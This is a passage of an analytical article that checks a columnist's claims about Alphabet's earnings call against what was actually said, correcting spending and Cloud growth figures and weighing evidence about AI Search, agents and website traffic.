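| Google spent $6 billion on physical assets in the quarter | On the call, with another figure | Capital spending was $44.9 billion |
| Cloud revenue rose 87% | On the call, with another figure | It rose 82% |
| Network revenue fell 1% | On the call | Correct |
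| Google's CodeMender tool finds and repairs security flaws | On the call | Correct |
| Developing AGI comes first when Google allocates computing power | On the call | Correct, and she quotes Pichai almost word for word |
| Pichai "keeps using the word 'agentic'" in connection with Search | On the call | He used it once in that context, without naming Search |
| People will be able to "buy with Google Pay" | On the call | Schindler mentioned it twice, both times for YouTube on television |
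| Search will connect to Instacart and Canva | Google elsewhere | Google announced this on 16 July; Instacart users still place the order themselves |
| Google has published a roadmap from AGI to superintelligence | Google elsewhere | Nobody mentioned superintelligence on the call |
| Flash-Lite is the main model routing searches for AI Overviews | Her inference | Google said only that it was rolling out in Search |
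| Better AI Overviews may reduce website traffic | Her inference | Plausible |
| Google held back a stronger Gemini while it worked on security | Her inference | Pichai gave another explanation |
| Agents will soon shop, check out and pay | Her inference | Google has described such a system, but "soon" is a guess |
| Negative free cash flow shows confidence | Her inference | Pichai said something similar about spending in 2027 |
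| Websites should become "actionable" | Her inference | This is advice, and nobody gave it on the call |

Most of the column's factual claims are correct, apart from the two wrong figures and the claim about Flash-Lite. But most of what a website owner would act on is in the column's inferences. A reader who took the whole column as a report of the call would think Google had told investors to expect agents that pay for things and less traffic to websites. On the call, Pichai talked about billions of clicks to websites and said there was still a lot of work to do before consumers got the agents.

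The claim about the word "agentic" overstated a real theme. Pichai used the word eight times, mostly about coding and business software, and applied it to Search only in his answer to Nowak. Google had said much more about agents in Search at I/O in May, so Haynes wasn't wrong about the direction, but the call added little evidence for it.

Haynes calls Flash-Lite the "new engine" of AI Overviews in her heading, but in her text she writes that it routes queries. If Flash-Lite only does the routing, it could make Overviews faster or cheaper without making the answers much better. Her prediction about traffic doesn't depend on Flash-Lite's role, since Google can improve Overviews with any model. But Agarwal and Sen compared searches with and without an Overview, so their experiment can't show whether a better Overview takes more clicks than a worse one.

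Haynes also went beyond what Pichai said about AGI. Pichai told the analyst Eric Sheridan that computing power for AGI development was Google's "first priority" and "the foundation for everything we do". Google could have that priority simply because its products depend on the resulting models. AGI may well be Google's ultimate goal, but Pichai didn't say so on the call. Haynes then applied his priority to superintelligence, which is far beyond anything he described. She defines it as a system that keeps improving itself until it surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

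Haynes and Southern also gave different explanations for why Google had no model as strong as its rivals' best. Haynes thought Google might be waiting until Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its security model, could make a more powerful Gemini safe to release. Southern reported problems with coding, and Pichai told Anmuth that Google needed a larger base model. The second explanation has much better support. Still, Google gave Gemini 4 to cybersecurity partners two weeks before everyone else, which suggests security affected how it released the model, even if it didn't cause the long wait.

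### The two wrong figures

Haynes wrote that Alphabet's cash flow was negative because it had spent $6 billion on physical assets. That number is the shortfall, rounded up from $5.9 billion. Alphabet's capital spending was more than seven times what she reported. If it had spent only $6 billion, it would have had about $33 billion left over.

The error about Cloud is smaller. Growth of 87% instead of 82% would have meant about $0.7 billion more revenue in the quarter. Search Engine Journal reprinted both errors from the version that Haynes had posted on her own website.

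Her argument still holds after the corrections, and the first one strengthens part of it. A company that spends $45 billion in three months is showing more confidence than one that spends $6 billion. It is also taking a much bigger risk, which the column doesn't convey. Spending is evidence of what managers expect, but they may be wrong, and a company that fears losing to its competitors may spend just as heavily as one that expects to win.

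A more serious weakness is the connection between the spending and Search. Asked about returns on computing capacity in 2027, Pichai said that strong demand "gives us the confidence to undertake those investments". He mentioned long-term deals and customers renewing them, which sounds like the cloud business. A bank's ten-year contract for Google's servers would not show that shoppers want an agent to buy their groceries. Haynes also needs evidence of demand from shoppers, and the call offered very little.

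She ended with the contrast between Network revenue, down 1%, and Cloud revenue, which she called "a staggering stat". The contrast suggests that Google is moving away from the web and toward AI, but Network revenue barely fell, and she doesn't mention that Search revenue grew 17%. Comparing Cloud with Search would have been fairer and still striking. Cloud had well under half of Search's revenue but added about $11 billion over the year, while Search added $9 billion.

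The advice to make websites actionable suits some owners better than others. A garden center, hotel or plumber sells goods or takes bookings, so accurate prices and a working booking form will help human customers even if AI agents never use the site. A newspaper or recipe site mostly offers information, which AI answers replace. Haynes's theory explains why such a site might lose visitors, but adding a tool may not replace the lost income.

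### Analysts who were more optimistic about Search

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same results. AdNews' *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'* (2026) quotes him as saying that strong growth in search ads supported Google's claim that AI is "additive to search, not a replacement". Southern had concluded much the same from the fourth-quarter revenue.

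Elliott's conclusion may be right, but ad revenue is poor evidence for it. Revenue would still grow 17% if people made as many searches as a year ago and AI answers replaced some of the old results pages, as long as ad clicks and prices rose roughly as much as they did in the second quarter. A holdout experiment would be much better evidence.

*Alphabet earnings*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, was closer to Haynes's view of the spending. It told investors to pay attention to the "real returns" on the spending, and expected free cash flow to stay negative in the coming quarters. As evidence of returns, it cited Cloud's backlog of contracted future revenue, which had grown from $108 billion to $514 billion in a year. The backlog supports Haynes's argument better than the spending does, because it shows what customers had committed to and not only what Alphabet hoped for. Ashkenazi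 expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years.

Morningstar also counted Search's growth and AI Mode's billion users among the encouraging signs. But the number of users doesn't measure the return on the money Google spent building AI Mode.

### After the October results

Search revenue growth fell again, to 12%, which gives at least a provisional answer to Southern's question about the slowdown. The first quarter's 19% was the high point of the run. He had written that forecasts based on continued acceleration might need revising in that case, and the fall in Alphabet's shares suggests that investors did revise them. It is still unclear whether growth will recover after two slower quarters, especially since exchange rates and harder comparisons contributed to the slowdown.

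His warning about website traffic also applies when Google's revenue disappoints, because the rate of revenue growth doesn't show whether websites are getting a larger or smaller share of the clicks.

Elliott's argument held up less well. In July he used ad revenue to argue that AI was additive. Anyone using the same measure in October would have concluded that AI was adding less than before, because Search revenue growth had slowed. But Google also reported its fastest growth in searches in five years for that quarter, and if it is right about that, AI may well be additive, as Elliott said.

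The evidence for Haynes's view of the spending is mixed. Xinhua reported that Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion, faster than the 87% she had mistakenly given for July. Cloud's operating profit more than tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion. These results supported Alphabet's confidence in demand for computing power, but free cash flow stayed negative, as Morningstar had expected.

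Search did less to justify the spending, since AI Mode was earning less than ordinary Search. Investors were less confident than Haynes. Love and Alba (2026) reported the fall in the shares in *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*. Net income did fall, by 24%, but the headline is wrong about sales, which rose 25%.

Search Engine Journal's writers continued to disagree about which part of the story mattered most. Forrester focused on the business, arguing that AI Mode was growing faster than it earned. Haynes again emphasized the merging of Search and AI and what she called the agentic era. Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, thought the future Google described could leave classic Search "on the margins". Google has a financial reason not to let that happen quickly, because ordinary searches still earn more than AI Mode queries, but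 it might let it happen anyway if it feared losing users to other AI products.

Haynes's predictions about agents can't be tested yet, because Google released Universal Cart only in October and a person still normally confirms each purchase. No one can tell yet whether AGI will change Google's purpose either, since Google hasn't built AGI.

The advice about actionable websites will be the easiest to test, but counting orders from agents would overstate the benefit. If agents place 50 orders with the garden center in a month, and 45 of those customers would have ordered on its website anyway, the agents have brought in only five new orders. The owner has to weigh the profit on those five against the cost of building and maintaining the tools.
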